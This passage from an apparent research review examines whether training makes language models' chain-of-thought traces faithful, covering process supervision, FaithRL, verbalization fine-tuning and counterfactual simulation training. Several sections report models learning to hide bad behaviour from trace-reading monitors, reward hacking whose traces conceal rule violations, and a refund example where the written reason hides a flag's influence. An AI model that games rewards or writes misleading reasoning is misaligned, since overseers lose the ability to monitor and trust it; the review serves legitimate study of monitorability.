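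The evidence on reinforcement learning is also mixed. Basu and Chakraborty cite work by Han and colleagues in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline in models that read both images and text, with another language model judging faithfulness. Rewarding the models only when their reasoning supported the answer helped keep reasoning and answers consistent, but the researchers could not make the models both faithful and robust to misleading captions.

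The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that neither fine-tuning nor the other methods tried so far reliably improve faithfulness on broader measures. It describes a 2024 experiment that fine-tuned models to make their traces more faithful. The gains were marginal and did not carry over to other tests. Since training aimed at faithfulness did so little, there is no good reason to expect that copying a teacher would improve it as a by-product.

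### Curated traces in open-weight models

Fine-tuning on selected traces is now a normal stage in training a reasoning model, at least among developers who publish their models' parameters and describe their methods. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, MiniMax-M1 and Nvidia's Llama Nemotron all went through it before reinforcement learning. Zhipu AI made GLM-4.5 by training three specialist models and distilling them into one. Smaller models may learn from traces alone. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that Qwen3-8B, for example, got its reasoning ability from a larger Qwen3 model, without reinforcement learning.

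Developers usually select these traces for more than a correct answer. DeepSeek processed the output of an earlier model, R1-Zero, to make it easier to read. In a later round, it removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. Alibaba removed traces that showed signs of guesswork, contradicted their own final answers, or were impossible to understand.

Such filters could affect faithfulness in opposite ways. Removing contradictions should encourage a student to rely on its trace, since faulty steps taught the arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong to bypass theirs. Removing guesswork may do the reverse, because the filter deletes traces that faithfully state that the teacher guessed but keeps those that present a guess as a confident derivation. The student then sees only derivations and learns to write one whether or not it has worked anything out.

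The same problem could arise with misconduct. If a teacher model flatters the user or exploits a flaw in a test, and a filter removes the traces that disclose this, the remaining examples show the behaviour without the disclosure. Whether this happens at a meaningful scale is an open question. Developers could test it by training one student on a teacher's filtered traces and another on the same teacher's unfiltered traces, then comparing how often each student's reasoning mentions the influence of a planted cue.

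## Does checking every step make the written steps count?

Under process supervision, a model writes its own steps and a grader scores each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the steps that scored well more likely. Fine-tuning on a template instead trains the model to reproduce steps that a program has already written. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, so it does not penalize a faulty step if the answer is right.

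### Who grades the steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), by Uesato and colleagues, compared the two methods. Outcome feedback was enough to make wrong answers rare, and it needed fewer labels. Process feedback, or an approximation of it, helped to make wrong steps rare as well. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published PRM800K, a collection of human labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Developers use such labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives one way to turn this estimate into a reward:

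```
reward for a step = log q(step is correct | problem, solution so far)
```

A step that the reward model rates 90% likely to be correct gets a penalty of 0.11, and one that it rates 10% likely gets 2.30. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a developer can score a whole solution by its steps' average score or by its weakest step's score.

Human labels are expensive, so a method called Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step gets a high score if many continuations reach the right answer. Later methods drop the separate labelling stage. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one that derives step rewards from labels on final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge both steps and answers,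 but rewards it only for its judgement of the answer.

### A wrong step and a right answer

A program that can check the slots of the refund template can also score a model's steps during training. Suppose a customer bought an item on 1 March and asks for a refund on 11 April, which is 41 days later. A model writes:

> From 1 March to 11 April is 43 days. The limit is 30 days. 43 exceeds 30, so the refund is refused.

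The program rejects the first sentence after redoing its calculation. It accepts the second, which matches the policy, and the third, which follows from the other two. The decision is right. The table compares this trace with a correct one and with one that miscounts the days as 14.

| Trace | Outcome score | Average step | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 days, limit 30, exceeds, refused | 1 | 1 | 1 |
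| 43 days, limit 30, exceeds, refused | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 14 days, limit 30, does not exceed, granted | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |

GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning in the maze study, compares each attempt with the average of its group. If two attempts contain "41 days" and two contain "43 days", outcome scoring gives all four a 1, so the model learns nothing from them. With average step scores, the group's mean is 0.83, so training makes "41 days" more likely and "43 days" less likely. But step scores alone don't distinguish the harmless mistake in the second row from the one in the third row that changed the decision, so developers often combine them with outcome scores. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) does this, checking intermediate results separately without judging the narrative around them.

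Math-Shepherd-style labels would miss the miscount, since nearly every continuation from "43 days" ends in a correct refusal. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) got exact labels by having a program build a valid chain of reasoning from rule templates, plant one wrong step and recompute everything after it. Training a reward model on these chains made it better at choosing among eight candidate solutions to logic problems, and raised the average score for a Llama model from 0.528 to 0.591.

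Chi and Wang also asked general-purpose models to find the planted mistakes. The best of them, Gemini 3.1, classified 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first wrong step in only 82.5% of chains. GPT-4o found it in 16.0%. A program that redoes the calculation doesn't miss these mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer it as a grader where one exists.

### Grading a template in chess

*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined a template with step grading. A program wrote an explanation of the three best moves in each of 10,000 chess positions that the engine Stockfish had analysed. Each explanation lists what each move captures, how play might continue and the player's chance of winning, and ends with the move that has the highest chance. Models fine-tuned on these texts learned the format, so a second program could find each of their claims by its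 place in the text and compare it with Stockfish's analysis.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model either for the right move alone or for both the right move and true claims. The combined reward gave more weight to the kinds of claim that the model got wrong most often. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Continuation moves matching the engine | Chose the move it rated highest |
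|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 32.3% | 96.1% |
| Then rewarded for moves | 53.4% | 0.452 | 18.3% | 72.1% |
| Then rewarded for moves and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 37.6% | 97.8% |

After training on moves alone, the model rejected its own top-rated move in 28% of positions, so its stated comparison did not determine those choices. Rewarding the claims fixed the explanations and halved the error in the stated chances, but made almost no difference to the moves. If the model chose its moves by comparing these chances, better estimates should have led to better moves. It may choose a move first and then give it the highest rating. One could test this by raising another move's rating in the trace and seeing whether the model switches to it.

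### Steps that the evidence supports

An engine can check claims about chess, but questions about a passage of text have no equivalent. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) call a step faithful to the context if the supplied documents support it or it follows logically from them. They distinguish this from whether the step reflects the model's own process. In their test set, 49.5% of the traces with an unsupported step still ended in the right answer. They chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary traces.

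They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, rewarding either correct answers alone or both correct answers and supported steps. For the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), a judge's score for supported steps fell from 67.7 to 63.6 with the answer reward alone and rose to 74.6 with both rewards. For the largest (8 billion), it fell from 78.3 to 76.1 with the answer reward alone and rose to 79.1 with both. Answers were also slightly better with both rewards. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was one of three models that had labelled the training data for the step reward, so some of the gain may reflect what this particular judge accepts. A second judge found similar gains, but a close relative of that judge had also labelled the data.

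Two methods from 2026 are called FaithRL, and they use different standards. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) count a step as faithful if it draws only on the facts required to answer the question, which their datasets list. A true statement about an irrelevant article therefore counts as unfaithful. Training makes only the faithful steps more likely when an attempt scores above its group's average, and only the unfaithful steps less likely when it scores below.

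Their method also changes the reward for answers. Let x₀ be the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and y₀ the share that it answered wrongly. A right answer earns y₀, a wrong one costs x₀, and refusing a question that the documents do answer earns nothing. With values of 0.541 and 0.328, which one Llama model had on one dataset, guessing pays only if the model is more than 62% likely to be right:

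```
0.328p − 0.541(1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.541 / 0.869 = 0.62
```

During training, the share of faithful steps written by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while ordinary GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. The effect on answers came mostly from the new answer reward. Averaged over three test sets, the model trained with GRPO alone got 82.8% of answers right and 14.4% wrong, and refused the rest. Adding only the step check gave 77.8% right and 12.0% wrong, while adding only the answer reward gave 79.8% right and 8.8% wrong. With both, the model got 82.4% right and 7.3% wrong.

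Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, use a looser standard. They count a sentence as faithful if the supplied passage supports it, even if it isn't needed to answer the question. A small detection model makes this judgement. They trained reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Before this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6.0% of its traces were free of unsupported sentences.

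Their version of FaithRL cuts a trace at its first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from the supported part, so that training can compare the two continuations. It also scores each sentence +1 or −1 when the answer is right, and every sentence −1 when the answer is wrong. The DeepSeek model's share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in traces that led to right answers on the news questions. Much of the improvement seems to come from cutting and continuing. Over five datasets, the model gave supported answers 66.2% of the time before training, 79.8% after training with the full method, and 67.2% after training without this step.

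The sentence scores also let the model earn points for sentences that were true but added nothing, so the researchers introduced a penalty for closely repeating an earlier sentence. The penalty grows with each repetition.

An unsupported sentence can still be informative about a model. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on false sentences in traces whose answers were right, and the DeepSeek model answered 59.5% of them unfaithfully. They kept the hardest of five questions each time, which inflates this figure, but the result still suggests that some false sentences expressed a real misreading of the passage. Like the 14-day limit in the refund example, such a sentence is invalid but may be faithful. Both FaithRL methods and Pham and colleagues reward something closer to validity than to faithfulness.

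### Rewarding consistency

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* uses "faithfulness" in yet another sense, to mean that the final answer matches the conclusion of the trace. The paper states that this is weaker than showing what caused the answer. The decline mentioned earlier was in this consistency, and it occurred as rewards for right answers raised a model's accuracy on questions about pictures, though results varied widely between runs.

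In some tests, the researchers started the trace with a false statement. One model continued from the claim that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture, concluded that they were at the top, and then correctly answered "bottom right". A reader can see that this trace did not determine the answer. When the researchers gave credit only for right answers that agreed with the trace, these contradictions became rarer. But a model can remove a contradiction by changing either the answer or the trace, so agreement alone doesn't show that the answer now depends on the trace.

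The reward also had the side effect of teaching the model to copy captions when the researchers combined it with training on pictures that had true or false captions. Copying a true caption into the trace and then into the answer earned the maximum score. When the model was asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and the caption wrongly named celery sticks, it wrote one sentence about celery sticks and gave that answer. A model trained on the same captions without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the picture and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The copied trace probably determined the answer, but neither the trace nor the answer was based on the picture.

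### Rewarding dependence on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured more directly whether answers depend on traces. They cut a trace of T tokens after each token k and recorded the probability p_k that the model then gave to its eventual answer:

```
causal importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T)
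```

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the model is sure of its answer before it writes anything, the score is close to zero. For a second measure, sufficiency, the researchers remove the answer from the trace and check whether another model gives the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together.

A three-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 40 reasoning tasks, with rewards only for right answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On the tasks where both ended up low, the model learned about as well when trained to answer without a trace. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. This fits earlier evidence that a model relies on its trace when it can't solve the task without one.

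Fine-tuning on a small number of good traces before reinforcement learning raised both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised them and kept accuracy about the same. Unlike the step checks, this reward targets the trace's influence on the answer, but it can't distinguish a true reason from a false one. Model A in the refund example, which relies on its trace but hides the flag's influence, would score well on both measures.

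Outcome rewards do not always make traces less informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) planted cues in questions and had another model check the traces for signs of the cues' influence. They calculated a score by multiplying the share of influenced cases that the monitor caught by the share of other cases that it correctly left unflagged. Training on mathematics raised the score by 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then lowered it by 0.04. Training on tasks with explicit instructions, such as a required format, raised it by 0.17 and then by another 0.03. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to greater dependence on the trace. The model may therefore have mentioned cues more often simply because it paid more attention to the question.

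### What pressure does to written reasoning

Any reward for good reasoning may teach a model to write better reasoning without changing what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a process reward model may favour steps that merely look plausible, and *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and open to exploitation because they are themselves trained. In 2025, OpenAI trained a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought and found that the model could learn to hide its bad behaviour from the monitor instead of giving it up.

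Leaving the trace out of the reward doesn't fully prevent this. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that pressure on outputs can affect the reasoning too. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise to writing safe-looking traces. Also, because each token depends on those before it, a safe-looking trace may make a safe output more likely, so training reinforces both.

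Even without this pressure to look safe, a faulty reward can produce behaviour that the trace doesn't reveal. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long, while their traces mainly discussed how to stay within the limit. Across three tasks, a monitor that read the traces caught only 18% of the violations. Yan and Hewitt suggest that a model reasons about what its prompt asks for, whatever behaviour the reward encourages.

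Supporters of step checks can reply that checking a fact is different from rewarding a good appearance. This is true of the miscount, since a program will reject 43 days however the step is worded, but it is less true of what a model includes in its explanation. Gui and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both had to deal with true sentences that added nothing to the reasoning, and the refund program can't flag an omitted reason.

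The program may even discourage the model from stating its real reason. Suppose a flagged customer asks for a refund on day 41, and the model refuses because of the flag. If it writes "The customer is flagged, so the refund is refused", the decision is right but the reason fails the check, because the policy doesn't mention flags. If it writes the usual sentences about dates, every step passes. An outcome reward would score both texts the same, but the step check scores the unfaithful one higher. By contrast, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives its highest reward when an inserted influence produces the target behaviour and the trace attributes the behaviour to that influence.

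On day 12, the result depends on how the shop scores decisions. Suppose it rewards agreement with its staff, who refused every flagged customer, and gives half the weight to the decision and half to the average score of the steps. A model that correctly grants the refund gets every step right but is marked wrong on the decision, so it scores 0.50. A model that writes "12 exceeds 30, so the refund is refused" gets one of its three steps wrong but is marked right on the decision, so it scores 0.83. The false explanation scores higher whenever the steps carry less than three-quarters of the weight.

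If the shop scores decisions by its policy instead, granting the refund earns 1 and the false refusal earns 0.33. Training then penalises the model whenever the flag changes a decision. An outcome reward alone would do the same. The step check adds only a reason to keep the text accurate.

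## Can a model be trained to explain its own behaviour?

The explanations considered so far give reasons why an answer is right. A developer can instead measure what influenced a particular model's answer, by changing the input and observing how the answer changes, and train the model on explanations that report the result. The correct explanation then depends on the model as well as the case.

### Explanations built from measurements

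Suppose the shop's model refuses every flagged customer and compares the dates for everyone else. A program runs the model on a flagged customer's order that is 12 days old, and the model refuses. The program then deletes the flag and runs the model again, and this time the model grants the refund. The program can now fill a new template:

> The refund is DECISION. Without the flag, it would be OTHER DECISION, so the flag EFFECT the decision.

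For this customer, it writes:

> The refund is refused. Without the flag, it would be granted, so the flag changed the decision.

The program could not have filled the second slot from the customer's record or the shop's policy. The explanation is also useful to the shop because it shows that the model is breaking the policy.

Changing one fact at a time can miss a cause, however. The table shows what the program would find for three customers.

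| Customer | Decision | After removing the flag | After moving the order's age across the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, day 12 | Refused | Granted | Refused |
| Flagged, day 41 | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Not flagged, day 41 | Refused | No flag to remove | Granted |

For the flagged customer on day 41, the flag and the late date are each enough for a refusal. Removing only the flag leaves the refusal in place, so the templated explanation is that the flag did not change the decision. A reader could wrongly conclude from this that the model ignores flags. The program would have to change both facts together to detect the flag's effect. The cue experiments below also remove one thing at a time, so they can miss effects in the same way.

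A model trained on such texts may not learn to describe its own decisions. In the shop's data, "changed" always goes with flagged customers whose orders are within the limit. The model could learn this as a fact about customers, with no link to how it decides, and its explanations would be correct until it began to decide differently. Correct explanations of familiar cases are therefore weak evidence that the model is describing its own behaviour.

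### Training a model to admit a cue

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state when a cue had influenced it, a method they call verbalization fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection, with and without a cue that pointed to a wrong answer.

If Llama gave the same answer with and without the cue, they paired the cued question with the reasoning Llama had written for the plain one. If the cue changed the answer and Llama had not said so, they had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the reasoning for the plain question as little as possible to make it acknowledge the cue and end with the cued answer. Llama almost never acknowledged a cue unprompted, so nearly all the acknowledgements in the training data come from Claude's edits.

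In one example, about a state law on trade with Cuba, Llama had answered C. It switched to B when the researchers made B its initial answer and asked it to reason without relying on that answer. The edited reasoning goes through the options and repeatedly mentions that the earlier response favours B. The measurement supports only the text's claim that the cue changed the answer from C to B. Nobody measured whether the cue affected Llama's view of each option along the way.

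The researchers used two of their seven cues for this training. They then applied reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward, which favoured the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. This simulates reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. For comparison, they trained one model with reinforcement learning alone and gave another consistency training first, which teaches a model to ignore cues by pairing each cued question with the reasoning for the same question without the cue.

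Their main measure is the share of all answers that a cue influenced without an admission:

```
hidden influence = influence rate × (1 − admission rate)
```

The table gives the results for the five cues that the researchers had not used in verbalization fine-tuning. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| First stage of training | Admission rate before RL | Admission rate after RL | Hidden influence before RL | Hidden influence after RL |
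|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Consistency training | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, so hidden influence could stay low only if the models admitted using them. Consistency training did best before reinforcement learning and worst after it, because the faulty reward undid what the model had learned about ignoring cues.

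Admissions became much more common in the model that had learned to make them, even though the reward did not depend on them. Turpin and colleagues had expected this. A model that already tends to write about a cue before following it can earn the reward with such a response, and reinforcement learning then makes the whole response more likely, including the admission.

The researchers left these five cues out of the first stage only. In another run, they left three cues out of both stages, and the models still came to follow these cues about 70% of the time. The model with verbalization fine-tuning disclosed this in 74% of cases, and its hidden influence was 15%, compared with 63% and 66% for the other two models.

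The cues were simple enough for a model to exploit without reasoning about them. The researchers warn that on harder tasks, where a model has to work out an exploit in writing, training it to write about exploits could lead it to find more of them.

### Rewarding what a reader can predict

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a trace if it lets another model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do on an altered question. In the refund example, the simulator would read the flagged customer's record for day 12, the trace and the refusal, then predict the decision for the same record without the flag. If the trace states that 12 exceeds 30, the simulator will wrongly predict another refusal, but if it attributes the refusal to the flag, the simulator will correctly predict a refund. Stating the original decision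 in the trace is not enough, because the simulator must predict the decision for the altered record.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model answers each question with and without a cue.
2. The simulator tries to predict the answer to the plain question from the cued question, the trace and the answer. It also makes a prediction without the trace.
3. If the trace leads to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. It tries up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly.
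4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The loss for one example is roughly:

```
loss = −R log p(successful trace and answer)
       − 0.4 R log(1 − p(failed trace and answer))
```

The weight R is 5 when the trace changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to right or right to wrong, and lower when the trace makes no difference.

All questions had two options. Hase and Potts trained on 1,000 questions with six cues and kept six other cues for testing. They measured success by how well the simulator could tell which answers a cue had changed:

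```
G-mean = √(share of influenced answers it detects
           × share of other answers it correctly clears)
```

A model that always attributed its answers to the cue would score zero, because the simulator would flag every uninfluenced answer as influenced. Training raised the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% after it, with false alarms on under 3% of uninfluenced answers.

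In one ethics question, a woman who had eaten her husband's last donut asked whether she was wrong. The cue was a remark that the user thought the answer was no. Before training, the model answered "No" and argued that the offence was minor. After training, it still answered "No", but wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "Yes" but would adjust its response to agree with the user. The new trace shows how the model answers without the remark.

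On MMLU questions with the six unseen cues, the trained model scored 81%. Reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting scored about 67%. It also took over five times as long to reach a similar level on familiar cues, and it lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words. Prompting Qwen3-235B with a description of the test and a request to write traces that would pass raised its score by 11 points, compared with 36 for training.

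Hase and Potts also ran verbalization fine-tuning on MMLU. It raised the score by 5 points, while their own method raised it by 27. Their comparison did not include the reinforcement learning that raised admissions from 43% to 94% for Turpin and colleagues, so it shows only that verbalization fine-tuning by itself is weaker than Hase and Potts's method.

The gains were much smaller when a language model altered the questions freely, for example by asking for the least instead of the most. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the rise came from more predictable answers rather than better traces. There was no gain on MMLU.

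Training can also make a trace accurate by changing the behaviour to fit it. The heavily weighted examples are mostly those in which the model followed the cue, so training on them encourages the model to follow cues as well as to report them. The researchers found that weights above 5 could increase the cues' influence, and chose 5 to keep it roughly constant. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it as legitimate either to change a model's self-descriptions to match its behaviour or to change its behaviour to match its self-descriptions. They warn that a model can also satisfy a consistency objective in trivial ways, and recommend training for ordinary performance at the same time. A refund model trained only for consistency, for example, could meet the objective by refusing every flagged customer and always giving the flag as the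 reason, which would not help the shop.

### Self-description or a habit?

A model could score well in these experiments by learning to mention any hint it sees. One way to check for this is to measure how often it blames a hint that had no effect on its answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained by Turpin and colleagues was tested on cues it had not seen in training. When these cues had not affected its answer, it correctly left them out of its explanation 97% of the time, so it had no general habit of blaming cues at that point.

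Later in training, the model developed a fixed habit of claiming to be influenced. The researchers averaged the share of influenced answers for which the model reported the influence and the share of uninfluenced answers for which it reported none. This average was 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77%, and had fallen to 57% near the end, when the model claimed influence almost every time. If it was reporting about 94% of real influences by then, it avoided false claims in only about 20% of the uninfluenced cases. By the final checkpoint, the cues influenced every answer, so the researchers had no uninfluenced answers left to test. A model that claimed influence out of habit would therefore also achieve the 94% rate in the table.

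The admissions also became less informative. After verbalization fine-tuning, many included both the cued answer and the answer the model would otherwise have given. After reinforcement learning, most mentioned only a hint that the answer was C. On questions with no cue, the model sometimes wrote that it was biased towards one of the first options. The researchers could not tell whether it had made this up or was reporting a real effect of the options' order.

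A model could also learn a subtler habit: saying the cue influenced its answer whenever the two agree. In Turpin and colleagues' tests, this would nearly always be right, because every cue pointed to a wrong answer that the model would seldom choose without it. Hase and Potts made one cue in five point to the right answer. With their cues, a model with this habit would make false admissions in at least 20% of the cases where the cue had no effect, far more than in their logic results. Their trained model must therefore have used a better sign of whether the cue had mattered.

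Their other tests show that this ability is narrow. They repeated the training with four cues that count against an answer, such as a fake comment in the prompt that marks one option as incorrect. The score for these dissuading cues rose only from 53% to 57%, while the score for persuading cues rose from 34% to 72%. The model learned to produce the right traces for the training questions but could not do so for new questions with the same four cues. With two options, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a model with a general understanding of what influenced its answers should have managed both. Hase and Potts suspect that the negative wording caused this, since language models have had trouble with negation before. The shop's flag is also a reason against granting a refund, so this failure could matter there.

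In another experiment, Hase and Potts put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to state in advance how a cue would affect it, without seeing one. It guessed, for instance by discussing a hidden answer key when the altered question quoted a professor. A model can hardly list everything that might sway it, so this is not a fair test of self-knowledge in general. But it suggests that the method teaches a model to report on a cue it can see. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between training on cues and training on freely altered questions.

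### Does the explanation follow when behaviour changes?

Fine-tuning on explanations also changes how a model answers ordinary questions, so explanations of its old behaviour may be out of date by the end of training. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used this change in *Introspective Coupling* to distinguish self-description from imitation. A model that has only memorised its training explanations should keep describing its old behaviour, while a model whose explanations are linked to what it does should describe its new behaviour, even though it was never shown explanations of it.

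Their explanations are close to the refund template. Qwen3-8B reads an MMLU question with a hint and must state how its answer would change without the hint. The required reply says that the response would, or would not, change to a particular option. The model replies directly, without writing a trace first. The loss has two parts:

```
loss = error in explaining the old behaviour
       + λ × drift away from the old behaviour
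```

The second part penalises the model for answering ordinary questions differently from before, but some drift remains. After training, the explanations matched the model's new behaviour in about 88% of test cases and its old behaviour in 78.5%. When the two behaviours differed and the explanation matched one of them, it matched the new one 79% of the time. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. It also appeared when the model explained its judgements of people's stories about their conflicts (82%) and its refusals (63%). Without training but with a few examples in the prompt, Qwen's explanations were right only 14% to 18% of the time.

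To check whether the first model's new behaviour was just easier to describe, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on explanations of it. This copy described the first model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% for the first model describing itself, even though the first model had never seen those explanations.

The researchers also copied the model's internal states from one question to another and recorded how each transfer changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on drift and 0.20 before training. This is direct evidence that the answer and the explanation came to depend on some of the same internal states. The link was weaker for the answer the model would give without the hint, and it appeared in only one direction of transfer.

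Guo and colleagues then combined the explanation training with other training data. In one test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" the "Lomar schema" assigns to a crystal, but saw no explanations for them. It could still state what it would answer without a hint in 90.5% of these cases, and in 79.8% of cases with nonsense questions it had never seen. In other tests, the extra data consisted of real conversations, unusually warm replies, web text or blunt refusals. Each changed the model's behaviour, and its explanations changed to match. For the shop, this suggests that a model could report a growing reliance on the flag without training on new explanations. But the researchers always ran the explanation training alongside the other training, so it is unclear whether the explanations would still match the model's behaviour after a later update.

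The researchers do not yet know what produces the coupling. Without the penalty on drift, it reversed, and the model described its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. When they replaced some of the training explanations with random wrong ones, coupling appeared if at least 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour and disappeared at 60%. Yet it persisted when all the explanations came from Llama, which agreed with the original Qwen in only 53% of cases. Accuracy fell to 69% in that test. A higher learning rate made the behaviour drift further and strengthened the coupling, which the researchers list as evidence against their own hypothesis. Fine-tuning that uses less compute by updating only small add-on matrices did not produce coupling unless the matrices were fairly large.

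The method is also limited in practice because the question always names the cue. A customer service manager who suspected the flag could ask about it, but the model has not learned to report an influence that nobody thought to ask about. Each model also learned only one task, with one form of question and answer.

### Training on steps that matter

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the effect of the model's own steps instead of its input. They replace one step of a trace with an irrelevant fact in a similar style, taken from a collection of 350,000 facts and sums, and let the model continue from there. The step's score is:

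```
score = log p(answer | question, original trace)
        − log p(answer | question, edited trace)
```

A score of 0.69 means the edit halved the probability of the original answer. The researchers keep edited traces with scores between 0.5 and 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored the false step or corrected itself, and above it, the text was usually incoherent. They then fine-tune the model on what it wrote after the inserted fact, giving more weight to traces with higher scores. For traces above a threshold, they add the correct answer at the end.

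The researchers applied this to three models, starting from 1,000 questions for each. They compared the results with those of models fine-tuned on answers alone and then prompted to reason step by step. Average scores rose on all three test sets. The table shows results on grade-school mathematics problems for different weights on the correct answers in training.

| Training | Mistral 7B, score | Mistral 7B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
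|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 1.16 | 50% | 0.58 | 90% |
| LIFT, full weight on answers | 1.71 | 41% | 1.33 | 87% |
| LIFT, half weight | 1.86 | 43% | 1.81 | 82% |
| LIFT, no weight | 2.29 | 24% | 3.14 | 39% |

The two aims conflict because the added answers train the model to be right even after a disrupted trace, while the rest of the training teaches it to follow the disruption. Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy at full weight, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 50% to 41%, a drop larger than the uncertainty they give for either figure. On questions that require combining everyday facts, its accuracy rose from 77% to 84%.

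Two other measures of dependence also rose, although the method does not train them directly. One involves removing a step and everything after it, and the other involves replacing a step but keeping the later ones. The models therefore learned more than how to react to the kind of edit used in training.

A high score is not always desirable, though. One test question explained that happy hardcore is energetic dance music and that funerals are sombre, then asked whether it would be unusual to play this music at a funeral. A small Qwen model correctly said that it would, both before and after LIFT. Before LIFT, replacing any step with an irrelevant sentence made no difference to the answer. Afterwards, each step scored about 3, meaning that replacing it made the correct answer about 20 times less likely. A careful reader would reread the question and give the same answer, but LIFT removes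 examples of this behaviour by discarding traces in which the model recovered. Like other rewards for dependence on the trace, it also doesn't measure whether the stated reasons are true.

### The cost in accuracy

Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024) give the best-known warning that training a model to be more faithful can make it less accurate, in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They scored each trace by how gradually the model became confident of its final answer, and fine-tuned models on high-scoring traces. They report that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this made Llama 3 8B more faithful but about 20 points less accurate.

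The size of this loss in accuracy depends on the comparison. Eight versions of training with traces gave between 50% and 61% correct answers, which is close to the untrained model's 56% but well below the 75% from fine-tuning on answers alone. Faithfulness also improved only slightly, from 0.23 to at most 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1. On two other sets of questions, training on answers alone raised Llama's faithfulness score more than any of the eight versions did. Ley and colleagues concluded that neither fine-tuning nor the other methods they tried improved faithfulness reliably.

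Later methods mostly avoid a loss of this size, although the researchers used different models and tests.

| Method | Model and test | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalization fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 73% | 70% |
| Counterfactual Simulation Training | gpt-oss-120b, science and mathematics | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Explaining hints, with real conversations | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 54.5% | 54.8% |
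| Explaining refusals, with web text | Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 54.5% | 47.8% |
| Faithfulness-aware fine-tuning | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 78.2% | 78.5% |

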